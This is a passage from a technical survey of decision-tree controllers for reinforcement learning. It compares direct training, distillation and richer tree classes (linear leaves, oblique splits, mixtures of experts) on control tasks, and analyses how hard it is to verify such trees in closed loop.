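Reinforcement learning can also train a tree directly, without a teacher and without searching through every tree. Topin and colleagues proposed an early version, iterative bounding MDPs, in 2021. The controller sees only bounds on each state variable, which at first cover the variable's whole range. At each step it can take an ordinary action or run a test, such as whether *x* is at most 1, which tightens the bounds. The bounds reset after each ordinary action. A policy that always makes the same choice for the same bounds is a decision tree, with tests as inner nodes and ordinary actions as leaves. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore, in principle, build the tree.

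Vos and Verwer took a different route with DTPO (Decision Tree Policy Optimization), in which the tree sees the whole state and each leaf holds a probability for every action:

1. Start with one leaf that gives all actions the same probability.
2. Run the tree for 10,000 steps, and estimate for each step whether the action turned out better or worse than expected.
3. In the states visited, raise the probability of the better actions and lower that of the worse ones.
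4. Fit a completely new tree to the adjusted probabilities, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
5. Repeat from step 2, and regularly test a copy that always takes the most probable action. At the end, keep the best copy.

Each round builds a new tree from scratch. The fit is greedy, as in CART, but a bad split near the root can be replaced in the next round. The experiments ran for 1,500 rounds, or 15 million steps. The table lists returns for four control tasks, with at most 16 leaves for both kinds of tree.

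| Task | VIPER's teacher | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | Network trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 306 | 367 | 494 | 493 |
| Acrobot | −66 | −87 | −85 | −79 |
| CartPole swing-up | 599 | 444 | 414 | 517 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −154 | −207 | −628 | −149 |

On CartPole, direct training does better mainly because VIPER had a bad teacher, which VIPER's own tree outperformed. On the pendulum, VIPER found a 16-leaf tree with a return of −207, while DTPO's tree reached only −628, so direct training can miss good trees as badly as imitation can. On Acrobot, both trees score about 20 points below VIPER's teacher. That may be the best 16 leaves can do, or both methods may have missed a better tree. OMDT can't be used to check because Acrobot's states are continuous.

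*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, which also trains an axis-aligned tree with PPO. It fits the tree by gradient descent, using a method called GradTree, and leaves the rest of the reinforcement learning unchanged. Earlier methods often trained a softened tree and then converted it into an ordinary one, which can lose much of the return. SYMPOL trains the ordinary tree directly, so it needs no conversion. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL earned significantly higher rewards than other tree learners on several tasks, most clearly on a lunar lander and a pendulum with continuous force. However, Kohler and colleagues note that SYMPOL often needed extra measures to stabilise training, such as changing the batch size as it proceeds, to match imitation.

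### Why reinforcement learning misses a tree with two leaves

The two-by-two grid has a known optimal tree, so Kohler and colleagues could check whether reinforcement learning finds it when the task is set up as an iterative bounding MDP, and it mostly doesn't. They tried 100 values between 0 and 1 for the reward the controller gets for each test, and ran each algorithm 100 times at every value. The two-leaf tree is always the best deterministic tree in this range, but the algorithms usually produced a tree with a single leaf that repeats one action forever.

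Q-learning ended with a single leaf in almost all of the 100 runs, even though the two-leaf tree has a much higher value. The two-leaf tree alternates between a test, which gives a reward of 0.5, and a move, so once at the goal it receives 0.5 and 1 in turn. With a discount of 0.99, its average value over the four starting cells is about 74. A single leaf that always goes down reaches the goal from only half of the cells and has an average value of about 50.

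Kohler and colleagues trace this to partial observability. Before the first test, all four cells look the same to the controller. Going down is the best action in the top right cell and useless in the bottom left, but the learner can store only one value for going down before any test. That value is an average over the cells the robot is in, and the mix of cells depends on the rest of the controller's behavior. Every change to one part of the tree therefore shifts the values for the rest, but Q-learning relies on improving each value separately.

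Algorithms that learn action probabilities have a further difficulty, because the best policy may be stochastic rather than a deterministic tree. A policy that chooses randomly between right and down needs no tests, reaches the goal within a few steps from any cell, and has a value of about 98.

Two comparisons support this explanation. Kohler and colleagues fixed the reward per test at 0.5 and tried a wide range of settings for each algorithm. Q-learning found the two-leaf tree in 3% of runs, but it found the optimal policy in 50% of runs when the controller received the true state as well as the bounds. Algorithms that use the true state only during training did somewhat better than the standard ones but still performed poorly.

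In the other comparison, the next state is random and doesn't depend on the action, so the task amounts to classifying four points. The mix of states within each set of bounds no longer depends on the controller's behaviour, and the problem becomes an ordinary, fully observable MDP. Here, reinforcement learning consistently found the optimal two-leaf tree.

Both comparisons change more than what the controller can see. When the true state is visible, the controller never needs a test, so it has less to learn. When transitions are random, actions have no later consequences, which makes any task easier. The two comparisons are still good evidence together, because the first keeps the later consequences of actions and the second keeps the need for tests.

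In an appendix, Kohler and colleagues also repeated Topin and colleagues' experiment, which had found direct training and imitation about equally good on the 200-step cart-pole with trees of at most four leaves. This time, the best settings for direct training averaged 139, while a typical imitated tree scored 185 and the best scored 200. A few directly trained trees scored as high as 175, but the most common ones repeated a single action or test forever.

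This is a serious problem for iterative bounding MDPs, but much less so for DTPO and SYMPOL, whose trees receive the full state at every step. Kohler and colleagues recommend either imitation or trees whose shape is fixed in advance, so that training only has to choose the tests and the actions. They count DTPO and SYMPOL among the fixed-shape methods.

### Half-cheetah is out of reach

The experiments with OMDT show that training causes much of the loss at eight leaves on several small tasks. The largest losses in the size sweeps occurred on tasks such as half-cheetah, which are too large for the exact methods. Even if each of half-cheetah's 17 state variables could take only ten values, OMDT would have to handle 10¹⁷ states, and it didn't finish tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, in two hours. Enumerating all trees is also infeasible. With ten thresholds per variable and only two levels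 for each of the six torques, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ trees with 1,024 leaves. dtPaynt can handle many states only if a tiny tree is good enough, and a tree with constant leaves for half-cheetah may have to be large.

The representation gap on these tasks is therefore unknown, but a better learner could put an upper limit on it. In Atari Pong, comparing VIPER with DAgger at 64 leaves was enough to show that training had been the problem, without an exhaustive search. A similar comparison could work on half-cheetah, where the pruning study's tree had a return of 5,023 and its teacher 8,898. If another 1,024-leaf tree reached 7,000, that would prove that at least half of the shortfall came from training.

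## Experiments that change the target: oblique splits, linear leaves, soft trees and mixtures of experts

Exact search is infeasible for half-cheetah, but researchers can still test whether the representation limits the student's return by giving the student a richer class of controllers and keeping the task, teacher and training states the same. The evidence that it does is strongest if the student recovers much of the lost return while staying small.

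Leaf count is not a fair measure of size here, because some leaves store far more numbers than others. With *d* state variables and *m* continuous actions, a constant leaf stores *m* numbers and a linear leaf stores *m*(*d* + 1). An axis-aligned test stores two numbers (the variable and the threshold), and an oblique test stores *d* + 1. For half-cheetah, with 17 variables and six torques, an axis-aligned tree with 64 constant leaves stores about 500 numbers. With 64 linear leaves it stores about 7,000, not far below the 8,200 in a tree with 1,024 constant leaves.

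### The richer classes on one example

Suppose the state is *s* = (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the angle of a pole and *y* its angular velocity. The action *u* is a force between −1 and 1, and a good controller pushes right (+1) when *x* + *y*/4 is positive and left (−1) otherwise.

An **oblique split** tests the sign of a weighted sum, *w*·*s* − *c*. With *w* = (1, ¼) and *c* = 0, two leaves copy this controller exactly.

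A **linear leaf** outputs *u* = *k*·*s* + *b* for every state that reaches it. If the controller varies its force smoothly near the upright position, say as *u* = 2*x* + *y*/2, one linear leaf copies it there.

A **soft split** replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability,

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(w\cdot s-c)}},$$

and outputs *p* times the right branch plus 1 − *p* times the left branch. The number α sets how steep the transition is. At *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 0.4, the weighted sum is 0.2. With α = 5 this gives *p* = 0.73, so the force is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. In a deeper soft tree, the weight of a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, so every leaf affects every action.

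A **mixture of experts** has several controllers π₁, …, π_E and a gate that gives each of them a weight:

$$g_i(s) = \frac{e^{\theta_i\cdot s}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j\cdot s}}.$$

With a soft gate, the output is the sum of the experts' outputs πᵢ(*s*), each weighted by *g*ᵢ(*s*). A hard gate uses only the expert with the largest weight. If one expert always pushes right and the other always pushes left, the hard gate is an oblique split and the soft gate is a soft split. The experts can also be whole trees.

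An **ensemble** adds up the outputs of several trees. For example, one tree could approximate 2*x* in steps and another could approximate *y*/2. Gradient boosting, a common way to train these ensembles, fits each new tree to the error that the earlier trees leave.

### Linear leaves on simulated robots

In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) compared several of these classes on eight control tasks, using trees of depth 6, which have at most 64 leaves. They ran VIPER with constant leaves and with linear leaves. They also ran NDPS, the program search from the racing experiments, in a language with oblique tests and linear leaves. A fourth method, π-PRL (Qiu and Zhu, 2022), trains programs in the same language on reward, without a teacher.

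| Method | Tests and leaves | Numbers stored, at most | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | axis-aligned, constant | 500 | 771 | 1,763 |
| VIPER with linear leaves | axis-aligned, linear | 7,000 | 4,600 | 3,485 |
| NDPS | oblique, linear | 8,000 | 3,672 | 3,569 |
| π-PRL (no teacher) | oblique, linear | 8,000 | 5,178 | 10,773 |

Linear leaves multiply VIPER's return by six on Walker2D, double it on HalfCheetah and raise it from 1,165 to 2,052 on Hopper. The kind of test and the depth limit stay the same, so at this depth the constant leaves caused a large part of the lost return. The return doesn't change on Swimmer, because constant leaves already did well there, and it falls slightly on Pendulum.

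The improvement requires storing 14 times as many numbers, and that storage could be used for more constant leaves instead. The pruning study's trees, with up to 1,024 constant leaves, scored 1,815 on Walker2D and 5,023 on HalfCheetah. At similar storage, linear leaves look much better on one robot and worse on the other. This is only a rough comparison, because the two studies used different teachers and Orfanos and Lelis don't report how well theirs performed.

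A richer class doesn't guarantee a better student, as the NDPS row shows. An axis-aligned test is a special case of an oblique one, so NDPS could have returned any of the linear-leaf trees that VIPER found. It still scored lower on Walker2D, so its search must have failed. On HalfCheetah, π-PRL found programs in the same language that earned three times the return of NDPS. At least 7,200 points of NDPS's shortfall on that task therefore come from the training method, which includes the decision to copy a teacher at all. As on the broken bridge, the teacher's gait may be hard to copy with 64 leaves even though another gait is easy.

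### Rewriting a small network as a tree

Orfanos and Lelis's own method, RES, trains a small neural network on reward and then rewrites it as an oblique tree with linear leaves, instead of fitting a tree. Each ReLU neuron in the network computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which sums are positive, the network is linear. The tree therefore checks the sign of each neuron's sum in turn, and each leaf holds the linear function for one combination of signs.

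Their example has two inputs and three neurons:

$$z_1 = -2.7x_1 - 0.8x_2 - 0.4,\quad z_2 = 0.2x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.6,\quad z_3 = x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 1.2,$$

and the output is −2 max(*z*₁, 0) − 2.4 max(*z*₂, 0) + 1.2 max(*z*₃, 0) + 1.4. At *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = −0.5, the three sums are −1.35, −0.3 and 1.75. The tree follows the branch "no, no, yes" to a leaf with the function 1.2*z*₃ + 1.4, which simplifies to 1.2*x*₁ − 0.12*x*₂ + 2.84. Its value is 3.5, the same as the network's output. Three neurons give three tests on each path and at most eight leaves.

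Such controllers can be very short. For MountainCar with continuous force, a network with one hidden neuron became a tree with two leaves, which Orfanos and Lelis simplified to "accelerate in the direction the car is already moving". It scored 92.2, above the threshold of 90 for solving the task.

With six neurons, RES averaged 4,797 on Walker2D and 7,741 on HalfCheetah. If all six neurons are in one layer, the network has 150 weights, which adds to the evidence from linear policies that HalfCheetah has a short controller. But RES trains on reward, so its success doesn't show whether distillation into the same class would work as well.

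Networks with 32 neurons did even better on most tasks, with a return of 11,428 on HalfCheetah. But on Swimmer, the average return dropped from 366 with six neurons to 271 with 32. The larger network can represent everything the smaller one can, so this drop is another training failure.

A tree for 32 neurons could have 2³², or about four billion, leaves. But in 100 episodes the networks used only about 200 to 5,000 combinations of active neurons, depending on the task, and Orfanos and Lelis removed the branches for the rest. A state that belongs on a removed branch now gets an action meant for other states, so the pruned tree is no longer an exact copy of the network, and a proof would have to cover the pruned tree itself.

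### INTERPRETER on robots and in Tennis

INTERPRETER, a 2024 method by Kohler and colleagues, produced the Atari programs that tested differences between coordinates. Testing a difference is a restricted form of oblique test, with two variables and fixed weights of 1 and −1. On simulated robots, INTERPRETER's programs with about 32 constant leaves matched their teachers on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed on Walker2D and Hopper.

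The HalfCheetah result is surprising, since the pruning study's much larger axis-aligned trees fell far short of their teacher. It is also hard to reconcile with Kohler and colleagues' later study, in which larger oblique trees did poorly on average across the robots. Such trees could still do well on one robot despite a poor average, but the HalfCheetah result needs replication before much can be concluded from it.

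The number of variables doesn't explain which robots were hard, because HalfCheetah has 17 and Hopper only 11. Episodes on Hopper and Walker2D end when the robot falls, while HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no such rule. This fits Cichocki's suggestion about Hopper, though four robots are too few to confirm it.

In Tennis, where INTERPRETER fell short with 64 nodes, Kohler and colleagues split the game by hand. They fitted one 32-node program for when the player is above the opponent on the screen and another for when the player is below, then added a test to choose between them. This mixture of two experts with a hard gate outperformed the single 64-node program. The gate tests the difference between the two players' vertical positions, which was already an input, so a single tree of almost the same size could have represented the whole mixture. The single tree therefore performed worse because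 of the fitting procedure or its data, and splitting the task made training easier.

Kohler and colleagues also found no benefit from VIPER's weights on Atari Pong. DAgger's programs did about as well as VIPER's with the same number of nodes, although Bastani and colleagues had found VIPER's trees roughly ten times smaller than DAgger's. Kohler and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference: their teacher provided action probabilities instead of Q-values, their trees had oblique tests, and they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. If the oblique tests are the reason, weighting matters most when the class of trees fits the task badly and leaves are scarce.

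### Mixtures of expert trees

A gate can also be learned. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, use decision trees as the experts. CART trees don't allow training by gradient descent, so the method alternates between the trees and the gate:

1. Start with a random gate and random trees.
2. For each labelled state, calculate each tree's share of responsibility, which is the gate's weight for that tree times the probability that the tree gives to the teacher's action, scaled so that the shares add up to 1.
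3. Refit each tree, counting every state in proportion to the tree's responsibility for it.
4. Move the gate a small step towards the responsibilities, and return to step 2.

This procedure replaces CART inside VIPER. In a grid world where the robot should go left on one side of a diagonal and right on the other, VIPER's tree had five leaves on a 5-by-5 grid and 11 on a 10-by-10 grid. Two experts with one leaf each were enough on every grid.

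Vasic and colleagues then compared the two methods on five standard tasks. They first increased the depth of VIPER's trees until the results stopped improving, which took a depth of 30 on Pong, so a tight size limit can't explain VIPER's scores. On cart-pole and Pong, both methods earned the maximum return, and the mixture only raised fidelity (from 97% to over 99% on cart-pole). Its best cart-pole controller is a single oblique test:

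```
if 2.18*position + 7.22*velocity + 20.64*angle + 25.33*angular_velocity > -1:
    push right
else:
    push left
```

VIPER's best tree for the same task had depth 6. On LunarLander, the best mixture scored over 260 and the best VIPER tree about 215. Both outperformed the teacher, which scored only 191, so the mixture's extra 45 points don't represent performance that VIPER lost in distillation. The experiment is good evidence that axis-aligned trees are inefficient when decision boundaries slope. It provides little evidence about the large losses on robots, because axis-aligned trees already do well on these five tasks.

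### What hardening a soft tree costs

Soft trees are attractive because gradient descent can adjust all their tests at once. To make the trained tree readable, researchers "harden" it by turning its probabilities back into yes-or-no tests. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva, Killian and colleagues trained soft trees on reward, without a teacher, and measured the return before and after hardening. Each hardened test kept only the variable with the largest weight, and each leaf kept only its most probable action.

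| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 499.5 |
| LunarLander | 97.9 | −88.0 |
| Tracking wildfires with two drones | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| StarCraft II, finding and defeating enemies | 6.6 | 4.2 |

Hardening barely affects performance on CartPole but ruins the LunarLander controller. The cause is unclear because the procedure changes several things at once. For example, hardening turns the test 0.6*x* + 0.5*y* > 0 into *x* > 0. If *x* and *y* are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the new test gives a different answer for 21% of states, even if the original probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. Keeping the weighted sum while making the test yes-or-no would avoid these differences and still leave a linear test that a solver can handle. Silva and colleagues kept only one variable per test because they wanted trees that people could follow, and they didn't measure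 the effect of dropping variables separately from that of making the tests yes-or-no.

Newer methods avoid this step: SYMPOL never softens its trees, and SkillTree fits an ordinary tree to the soft tree's choices.

### Sums of trees

An ensemble can need far fewer leaves than a single tree. For the linear law with 17 equally important variables, a single tree with constant leaves needs 10¹⁷ leaves to keep the error within 10% of the largest action. An ensemble that gives each variable its own ten-leaf tree and adds the 17 outputs meets the same bound with 170 leaves. Each tree is wrong by at most 10% of the largest value of its own term, so the sum is wrong by at most 10% of the largest action.

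As with separate trees for separate torques, this saves storage without making the proof easier, because the leaves still combine into 10¹⁷ boxes.

This works so well only if the control law is also a sum of one-variable functions. If the right action depends on whether *x* and *y* have the same sign, no sum of one-variable trees can represent it. The ensemble then needs trees that test both variables, which gradient boosting can build.

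### Which proofs still work

The table applies to piecewise linear systems, such as toy Pong or the linear approximation of cart-pole, where only the student can make the closed loop nonlinear.

| Student | Closed loop | Methods that still apply | Source of extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblique tests, constant leaves | piecewise linear | SMT and mixed-integer linear solvers | regions have sloping sides, so methods that track boxes become less precise |
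| Linear leaves | piecewise linear | the same solvers, and stability analysis of the leaf at the target | each leaf gives the system different dynamics |
| Experts with linear or constant leaves, hard gate | piecewise linear | the same solvers | each step has to compare the experts' gate values |
| Soft tree | nonlinear | nonlinear solvers, or linear upper and lower bounds on each sigmoid | every leaf contributes at every step |
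| Experts with a soft gate | nonlinear | the same as for soft trees | every expert contributes at every step |
| Sum of ordinary trees | piecewise linear | SMT and mixed-integer linear solvers | the trees' leaves combine into a product of cases |

The hard gate belongs with the linear methods even though its formula contains exponentials. All the experts' weights have the same denominator and the exponential function is increasing, so the expert with the largest weight is the one with the largest θᵢ·*s*. Vasic and colleagues used this to write the gate as linear comparisons for an SMT solver. With a soft gate, the output depends on the exact weights, so the exponentials remain.

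A small detail can also remove this property. For Walker2D, HalfCheetah and several other tasks, Orfanos and Lelis pass the output of each linear leaf through a hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that keeps the action within its limits. This makes the leaves nonlinear, although the tests stay linear, so a linear solver would need upper and lower bounds on the curve.

### When the student becomes a network again

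One objection to enriching the student is that, if we keep going, it eventually becomes as complicated as the original neural network and no easier to verify. RES is a concrete example, since its trees are neural networks in another notation.

How quickly this happens depends on the number of neurons and state variables. Each neuron in a single hidden layer divides the state space with one flat cut, and *n* such cuts in *d* dimensions produce at most

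$$\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n}{k}$$

regions. A tree that copies the network exactly needs a leaf for each region in which the network computes a different linear function.

| Neurons | Regions with 2 variables | With 4 variables | With 17 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22 | 57 | 64 |
| 32 | 529 | 41,449 | 3.0 billion |
| 256 | 32,897 | 178 million | about 10²⁶ |

For MountainCar, which has two variables, even a fairly wide network gives a manageable tree. With half-cheetah's 17 variables, ten neurons give up to 1,024 regions, and 32 neurons give far too many to list. A solver that works directly on the network doesn't need such a list, so writing out the exact tree is probably no longer useful at that size.

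*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the tree form helps when the tree is still small enough to write out. The method also rewrites ReLU networks as trees, for controllers that choose from a list of actions. Before adding a branch, it solves a linear program to check whether any state can reach that branch, and omits it if none can. The paper calls these trees soft decision trees, but each state follows a single path, so they are ordinary oblique trees.

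The network and its tree choose the same action in every state, so any difference in verification time comes from how the formula is written. The network's formula needs an extra variable for every neuron, while the tree's formula gives the action directly from the state. With a method that computes the reachable states one step at a time, verification using the tree was up to 21 times faster on MountainCar but only up to twice as fast on CartPole, which has four state variables. The advantage grew with the number of layers in the networks tested, so the experiments did not reach a size at which it disappears.

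Long horizons also remain difficult in tree form. When Chang and colleagues put all the steps into one formula for a MountainCar network with a single hidden neuron, the solver exceeded the 60,000-second limit beyond 38 steps. For the equivalent three-leaf tree, it exceeded the limit beyond 64 steps. On CartPole, it did so beyond ten steps for every controller in either form.

Researchers who build richer students answer the objection in several ways. Chang and colleagues see equivalence as an advantage, because one can verify the tree and run the network, and the proof covers both. Ordinary distillation can't offer this, because the student and the teacher differ. Orfanos and Lelis keep the controller small and use a large network only during training, to estimate returns, so the large network never needs translating. They accept that longer programs are harder to read. Vasic and colleagues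 present their mixtures as a compromise that gives up some of a network's expressive power to make verification easier.

Their own measurements suggest the limits of this compromise. Proving that a cart-pole controller keeps the pole up for ten steps of the linear approximation took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight. The number of experts affected the time more than the depth of their trees did. The extra experts are unnecessary on cart-pole, since a single oblique test already balances the pole. On half-cheetah, where more expressive students recover far more return, neither Orfanos and Lelis nor Kohler and colleagues attempted a closed-loop proof.

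## Theory: how hard it is to verify a tree in closed loop

A single decision of a tree is easy to check, even if the tree is large. Closed-loop verification is harder because the number of possible leaf sequences can grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Checking one decision

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compute exactly the smallest error in the measured state that would change a tree's action. Each leaf covers a box of states. For every leaf with a different action, the method measures how far each variable would have to move to bring the state into that leaf's box. The largest of these movements is the distance to the leaf, and the distance to the nearest such leaf is the smallest error that changes the action. The method needs only one pass through the tree, so its running time is roughly proportional to the number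 of leaves.

The same question is NP-complete for an ensemble, because *K* trees with *n* leaves each can combine their leaves in up to $n^K$ ways. Chen and colleagues show that verifying an ensemble is still manageable if there are few state variables. All the trees test the same state, so any overlap between their leaves' boxes is also a box, and with *d* variables the verification time grows at most as $(2Kn)^d$.

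A closed loop over *K* steps also combines *K* leaves, one per step. But the state changes between tests, and the dynamics stretch and tilt the boxes, so this shortcut doesn't apply. Closed-loop verification can be hard even with two variables.

### A tree can run any program

The usual closed-loop question is the reach-avoid problem, which is whether every run from a given set of starting states reaches a goal set without entering an unsafe set on the way. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proved that this problem is undecidable if the number of steps has no limit, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every tree. This holds even for dynamics as simple as $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, where each step adds the action to the state.

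In the proof, the tree simulates a two-counter machine. Such a machine follows a numbered list of instructions, each of which can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter, jump to another instruction if a counter is zero, or stop. Two-counter machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they ever stop.

Three state variables hold the counters *c*₁ and *c*₂ and the number *p* of the current instruction. The tree first tests *p* to find the instruction, then tests a counter if necessary. If instruction 5 is "jump to 2 if *c*₁ is zero", that part of the tree amounts to this:

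```
if p == 5:
    if c1 <= 0: add (0, 0, -3) to (c1, c2, p)
    else:       add (0, 0, +1) to (c1, c2, p)
```

The stop instruction sets *p* to 0, the goal, so the loop reaches its goal exactly when the program stops. The problem is therefore undecidable even when the tree is small, with at most two leaves per instruction, and the starting set is a single state. However, the proof needs unlimited time and unbounded counters.

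Reachability can remain undecidable even when the state stays within fixed bounds. *On the Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille et al., 2016) studies systems that follow a different linear rule in each region of the unit square. Reachability is undecidable for these systems because the infinitely many digits of a single number can serve as memory. If the system rounds its state to a fixed precision after every step, it has only finitely many states, so reachability becomes decidable.

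### With a limit on the number of steps

Schilling and colleagues proved that the reach-avoid problem with a time limit is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

This proof uses a Turing machine that can write only on the tape cells that hold its input and two end markers. One state variable stores the symbol in each cell, and two more store the machine's internal state and its position on the tape. The tree looks up the internal state, the position and the symbol there, and the leaf makes the corresponding change. The number of leaves is the product of the numbers of internal states, cells and symbols. In Schilling and colleagues' example this is 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. (Their proof gives the tree's size as growing with the sum of these numbers, but the theorem still holds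 because the product is polynomial too.)

The time limit in the proof has to be long enough for the machine to go through all its configurations. With 30 cells and four symbols, the tape alone has about 10¹⁸ possible contents, so the limit is more steps than any robot runs for.

For practical horizons, the worst case is somewhat milder. Bazille and colleagues proved that, if the problem's description must grow in proportion to the number of steps, deciding whether any run reaches a given region is NP-complete with two or more variables. They encode the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. One variable stores the position in the list and the running total. Each step reads one digit of the other variable, which determines whether to add the current number to the total. Simulation can easily check a single starting state, but the starting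 set contains every combination of digits, which means 2⁵⁰ combinations for a list of 50 numbers.

These results rule out a method that is fast for every tree, but a particular distilled tree may still be easy to verify. The systems in the proofs have to preserve small differences between states, since one changed digit or counter can alter the final result. A good controller usually brings many different starting states to the same small region, where one analysis can cover them together. Worst-case hardness is also no reason to prefer a network, because loops with neural controllers can simulate Turing machines too.

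### Copying the tree once per step

Bastani and colleagues' solver formula contains a copy of the tree and the dynamics for every step, so its length grows in proportion to the number of leaves times the number of steps. A tree with 385 leaves, like their Atari Pong tree, adds 3,850 leaf cases over 10 steps and 77,000 over 200. Solvers can handle formulas of this length.

The number of possible leaf sequences grows much faster. Over 10 steps, a tree with 385 leaves allows 385¹⁰ sequences, or about 7 × 10²⁵. A solver that checked a billion per second would need over two billion years.

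Solvers avoid this by excluding many sequences at once. If no state in leaf 12 can move to leaf 300 in one step, a single contradiction rules out every sequence in which leaf 300 immediately follows leaf 12. The toy Pong proof covers 40 steps of a 16-leaf tree, which allows about 10⁴⁸ sequences, yet the solver took less than five seconds. The number of sequences is therefore an upper limit on the solver's work, but a poor predictor of how much work a proof will take.

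Predicate abstraction groups states by which conditions on a list they satisfy, such as whether the pole leans right. A solver checks which groups can lead to which others in one step, so it doesn't have to reason about whole sequences. A search then looks for a path from the starting groups to an unsafe one. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023) applies this method to neural networks, and *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) extends it to ensembles of trees.

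Grouping states can cause false alarms. The states in a group that are reachable from the start may not be the ones that lead to an unsafe group, so a path between groups may not correspond to any real run. More questions make the groups finer, but *q* questions can produce up to 2^q groups.

### Pushing boxes through the loop

Set propagation, the method of Schilling and colleagues, follows whole sets of states forward in time. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, use a version for controllers that act at fixed steps:

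1. Start with a box that contains all the starting states.
2. Cut the box wherever it crosses a boundary between leaves, so that every piece lies in a single leaf.
3. Apply that leaf's action to each piece, and enclose the result in a new box.
4. Check whether any new box overlaps the unsafe set.
5. Repeat from step 2 with all the new boxes.

If no box overlaps the unsafe set up to the horizon, the controller is safe for every start in the original box.

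The one-variable system from the section on smooth controllers shows how the boxes multiply. The rule is $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t$, and the tree applies −0.75 from zero upwards and +0.75 below zero. Starting with the states from 0.1 to 0.3, the propagation goes as follows:

- After one step, the box extends from −0.6 to −0.3.
- After two steps, it extends from −0.15 to 0.3. It crosses zero, so the method cuts it in two.
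- After three steps, the boxes are −0.75 to −0.3 and 0.525 to 0.75.
- After four steps, they are −0.375 to 0.3 and 0.0375 to 0.375. One of them crosses zero again, which makes three pieces.

In the worst case, every box touches every leaf at every step, and there are as many boxes as leaf sequences. But most boxes are small and lie inside one leaf. If each box splits into *k* pieces on average, there are about $k^T$ boxes after *T* steps.

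| Average pieces per box (*k*) | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 52 |
| 1.05 | 1.6 | 11 | 17,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 190 million |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 9,100 | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 385 (every leaf, every time) | 7 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10¹²⁹ | 10⁵¹⁷ |

If *k* is 1.05, one box in 20 splits in two at each step, and if *k* is 1.1, one in ten does. The difference hardly matters over ten steps, but after 200 steps the higher value gives about 11,000 times as many boxes. With four state variables, each box takes at least 32 bytes at ordinary precision, so the boxes at step 200 would take about 6 gigabytes at *k* = 1.1 and over 200 petabytes at *k* = 1.2. A proof can therefore run out of memory suddenly as the horizon grows.

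### What makes boxes split

A simple model shows how *k* depends on the tree and the task. Suppose each variable's thresholds are evenly spaced, and every box is 1% as wide as the gap between thresholds. For each variable, there is then a 1% chance that a threshold cuts the box, so *k* is 1.01⁴ ≈ 1.04 with four variables and 1.01¹⁷ ≈ 1.18 with 17. After 200 steps, there are about 2,900 boxes with four variables and 5 × 10¹⁴ with 17.

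Doubling the number of thresholds per variable raises the four-variable count from 2,900 to 7.6 million. Doubling the width of the boxes has the same effect, so a wider starting set also makes the proof harder. The model is crude, since real boxes change width as they move and become narrower when cut.

Only thresholds near the reachable set add much to the work of verification. Leaves in regions that the loop never enters add almost nothing, even if there are thousands of them. A box that crosses several leaves with the same action does not need to be cut either. In Schilling and colleagues' experience, the work depends more on how often the reachable states partly cross a decision boundary than on the size of the tree.

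Unstable dynamics also force boxes to split. Inside a leaf with a constant action, the one-variable system stretches every box by a factor of 1.5, and cutting a box doesn't reduce the total width of its pieces. After *t* steps the pieces have a total width of 0.2 × 1.5^t, but none is wider than 0.75. So after 200 steps there are more than 10³⁴ pieces, unless the method merges or discards some.

The same argument applies to an inverted pendulum. In the example from the section on lower bounds, deviations in the growing direction increase by a factor of about 1.08 per step, or about 9 million over 200 steps. If the starting set covers a tenth of the permitted range in that direction, exact propagation through a tree with constant leaves ends with at least 890,000 pieces. Adding leaves can't prevent this, because the stretching happens inside each leaf.

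### Jumps and smooth controllers

Schilling and colleagues point out that a neural controller with continuous actions usually takes similar actions in similar states, whereas a tree may take very different ones. In the one-variable system, the tree sends the states −0.01 and 0.01 to 0.735 and −0.735, while the smooth controller *u* = −*x* sends them to −0.005 and 0.005. If the initial box runs from −0.1 to 0.1, the smooth controller produces one box half as wide, and the tree produces two boxes 1.2 apart.

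The analysis benefits from smoothness only if it tracks how the action depends on the state. If it uses only the fact that the states and the actions both lie between −0.1 and 0.1, it has to allow for the largest state together with the largest action. The next box then extends from −0.25 to 0.25, 2.5 times as wide as the original, although the true set has shrunk by half.

This dependence is hard to compute exactly for a network, but the action of a tree with constant leaves is known exactly whenever the box lies within a single leaf. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a line of research that trains controllers with a constant action on each of finitely many regions so that the verifier never has to approximate a network. A tree with linear leaves has some of both advantages, because its action is an exact linear function inside each leaf and nearby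 states in the same leaf can move closer together.

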